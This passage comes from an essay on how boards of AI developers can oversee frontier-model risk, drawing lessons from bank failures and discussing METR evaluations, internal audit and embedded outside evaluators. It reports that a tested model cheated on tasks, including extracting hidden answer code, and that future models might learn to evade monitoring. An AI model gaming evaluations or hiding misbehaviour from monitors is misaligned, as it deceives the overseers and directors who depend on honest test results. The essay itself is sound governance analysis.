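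It also relies on an index of successive models' abilities. Mythos 5 scored above the historical trend, but by a similar margin to its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and Anthropic took this as a sign that progress was not accelerating further. That may be correct, but when each model is compared with the last, one model above the trend makes the next look normal. Directors could ask staff to say in advance how large a jump would change their minds. They could also insist on seeing the result under the old measure whenever staff adopt a new one. Silicon Valley Bank's directors would then have seen that the bank was back within its limit only because of a new assumption about deposits.

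One company's card cannot show how common such changes are among developers.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the research group METR tested a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got three very different figures for its 50% time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by estimating how long it would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explained that the horizon is not how long the model can run. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes.

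The difficulty was that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, though it thought the prompts and the wording of the tasks could also affect the rate.

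Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It completes two properly, cheats on five and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 20% of the time, so its horizon is probably below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 70% of the time, so its horizon is probably above 16 hours. If the testers discard the five cheating attempts, it succeeds on two of the remaining five, or 40%, and the testers have half as much evidence.

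METR faced the same choice across all its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the lowest result with the score of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest with a human working week.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What a director might conclude from this figure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, so its release raises no new questions |
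| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model can do nearly two weeks of skilled work, a large advance |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts | The model can do nearly seven weeks of work and may soon automate research |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The interval around the middle one runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research.

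An executive could put 11.3 hours in a board paper and truthfully describe it as the result of METR's standard method. The directors would get an accurate figure without learning how little anyone knew, as Lehman's directors did when they heard the August average. They would also miss what may be the most important finding, that the model cheated unusually often, because none of the three figures shows it. A useful board paper would give all three figures and explain in a sentence why they differ.

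METR was somewhat reassured because the model's cheating had been fairly easy to see and OpenAI had detected and shared other incidents, so it thought OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR warned that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A director used to bank reports, however, would naturally see fewer incidents as good news.

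### Where the comparison is weak

A bank revalues much of what it owns every day, which is how Goldman Sachs's executives noticed ten losing days in a row. An AI developer has no daily loss figure, only alerts and incident reports, which come irregularly and depend on staff recognising a problem. Its risks can also change quickly between board meetings. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major new models appear roughly every 110 days, so a board that meets every quarter might consider a different model at almost every meeting.

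Developers also lack a common unit of risk. Lehman could say it was $97 million over a limit, but nobody can add the risk of a biological attack to the risk of a cyberattack. Developers describe risks in words instead, which are easy to misread. The summary of Anthropic's June card originally described the risk of the model acting against its developer's intentions as "low", although the body of the card said "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days later. The mistake made the model look slightly more dangerous than staff believed, but few directors could have said how much riskier "low" was than "very low". One advantage of having no common unit is that nobody can make a large risk disappear by subtracting something else from it.

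AI developers also have little history of losses. Schuett observed that they often have to rely on forecasts because many of the risks have no precedent. UBS had plenty of data but was misled because the data came from good years. A developer's directors have less data, but they may find it easier to see that they are reading a guess.

Other differences favour the developers. Bank directors answered to shareholders who had been enjoying the profits, while a non-profit controls OpenAI and a trust elects part of Anthropic's board. AI developers' directors can also read system cards themselves and hear what outside experts think of them, whereas Lehman published nothing comparable about its limits. But the developer's own staff write the cards. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that in his company's long reports "we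 are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### Internal audit and a risk officer

Schuett proposed that developers set up an internal audit team that reports to the board instead of the chief executive and checks how well the company manages its risks. In his scheme, a CRO tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the CRO's methods. The auditors could sit in on discussions of test results, ask why staff had not run a particular test, and check whether the company was following its own safety policy. They could also receive complaints from staff who were afraid to go to their managers.

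When Schuett revised the paper in 2024, he found no public sign that any leading developer had such a function, or a chief risk officer or board risk committee. OpenAI's board set up its safety committee at around that time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has since put some pressure on developers. According to Gomez and colleagues, it requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board.

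Gomez and colleagues considered what the auditors should examine. Audits of a model's abilities give the most direct evidence, but they need rare expertise, delay releases and soon go out of date. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, cause less delay. Audits of governance, such as who can stop a release, are the cheapest and stay valid longest.

The bank cases suggest that this ranking could lead a developer to choose the easy audits and leave the hard ones to someone else. HBOS's internal auditors, for example, left it to others to assess the quality of the loans. An AI auditor who confirmed that a committee had met and approved a model, without asking whether its tests were sound, would falsely reassure directors. An audit of OpenAI's systems in May 2026 might have been much more useful, because models under test had already reached the internet.

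Schuett acknowledged that managers often find informal ways to influence their auditors, and that few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Gomez and colleagues suggested combining an in-house head of audit with outside specialists, which would ease the shortage of expertise and might help auditors stay independent.

A CRO with direct access to directors would be easier to introduce. Anthropic already has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision on how a new model affects the company's assessment of its risks. Walker's proposed protections for bank CROs would make it safer for such an officer to give the board an unwelcome answer. But American banks required by law to appoint a CRO did not become less risky, and a CRO who believes a faulty measure will pass it on in good faith, as UBS's risk staff did. Schuett's auditors would then be more useful, if they understood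 the measure better than the CRO did.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei proposed the more unusual remedy of giving outside evaluators access to AI developers similar to that of employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. The access would be permanent, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

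On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun work with company computers, office space and access to internal tools. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents but can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) added that METR can object publicly to a removal as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

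These terms are much stronger than those METR had with OpenAI in June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It also thought a test before release could not establish whether models were learning to evade a company's monitoring, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems. Employee-level access should make it possible to investigate this.

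Adams and Ferreira described a chief executive's motive for keeping facts from a strict board. Evaluators inside the company weaken that motive, because the executive gains little by withholding facts that six outsiders have and can publish. But directors should not have to wait for publication. They could ask to meet METR regularly without executives present, and to hear about any dispute over what METR may examine. Lehman's audit committee relied on its outside auditor to pass on what the auditor learned, and never heard about Repo 105.

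Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but admitted that the parallel was imperfect. Unlike a bank, which does not choose its examiners, Anthropic chose METR. CNA reported that experts were concerned about this, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Silicon Valley Bank is also a reason for modest expectations, since even supervisors with legal powers did not get it to fix its faults in time.

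### Too many reports, too little expertise and boards that agree

Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, wrote in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that evaluators with employee-level access would receive as many documents as an employee does, and he expected them to spend most of their time keeping up and to leave some unread. His company sells security services, which may bias him, but Lehman's risk staff of about 450 supports his point.

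Too many reports would also be a problem for an AI developer's directors. If a developer adopted every proposal, its board would receive reports from the chief risk officer, the internal auditors, the embedded evaluators and an outside auditor, in addition to the system cards. Schuett warned of "assurance fatigue", in which a board gets so many uncoordinated reports that it still misses the gaps between them. He suggested combining reports where appropriate. This would save directors' time, but whoever combined the reports would also decide what to leave out. Internal audit should do this rather than the chief executive's office, and directors should still be able to read the originals.

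Directors' lack of technical expertise is a harder problem. A director without a technical background could read all three of METR's figures and still not know whether to approve a release. A few technically trained directors might see dangers that their colleagues miss, as John Mack did at HBOS. The others can still ask how the testers treated cheating, whether a result assumes that the safeguards work, and which version of the model they tested. They can notice when a question goes unanswered, though they need an expert to judge the answers they get.

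None of these proposals would do much about a board that understands the risk and agrees to take it, as RBS's did over ABN AMRO. AI developers face commercial pressure at least as strong as the banks did, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public. Some directors may also agree with management on principle. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful developer can move the rest of the industry towards safer practices, and that this works better if the developer is in the lead. He acknowledged that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A director who accepts this argument could read that a model is near a dangerous threshold and vote to release it with a clear conscience, on the grounds that a less careful company would otherwise get there first.

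Embedded evaluators would help somewhat even then, because their published findings could alert governments and the public to a risk the directors had accepted. In his November essay, Amodei went further and proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators, testing and audits, and limit how fast developers may let AI improve itself. A legal limit would bind a developer even if its directors were fully informed and all wanted to go faster.
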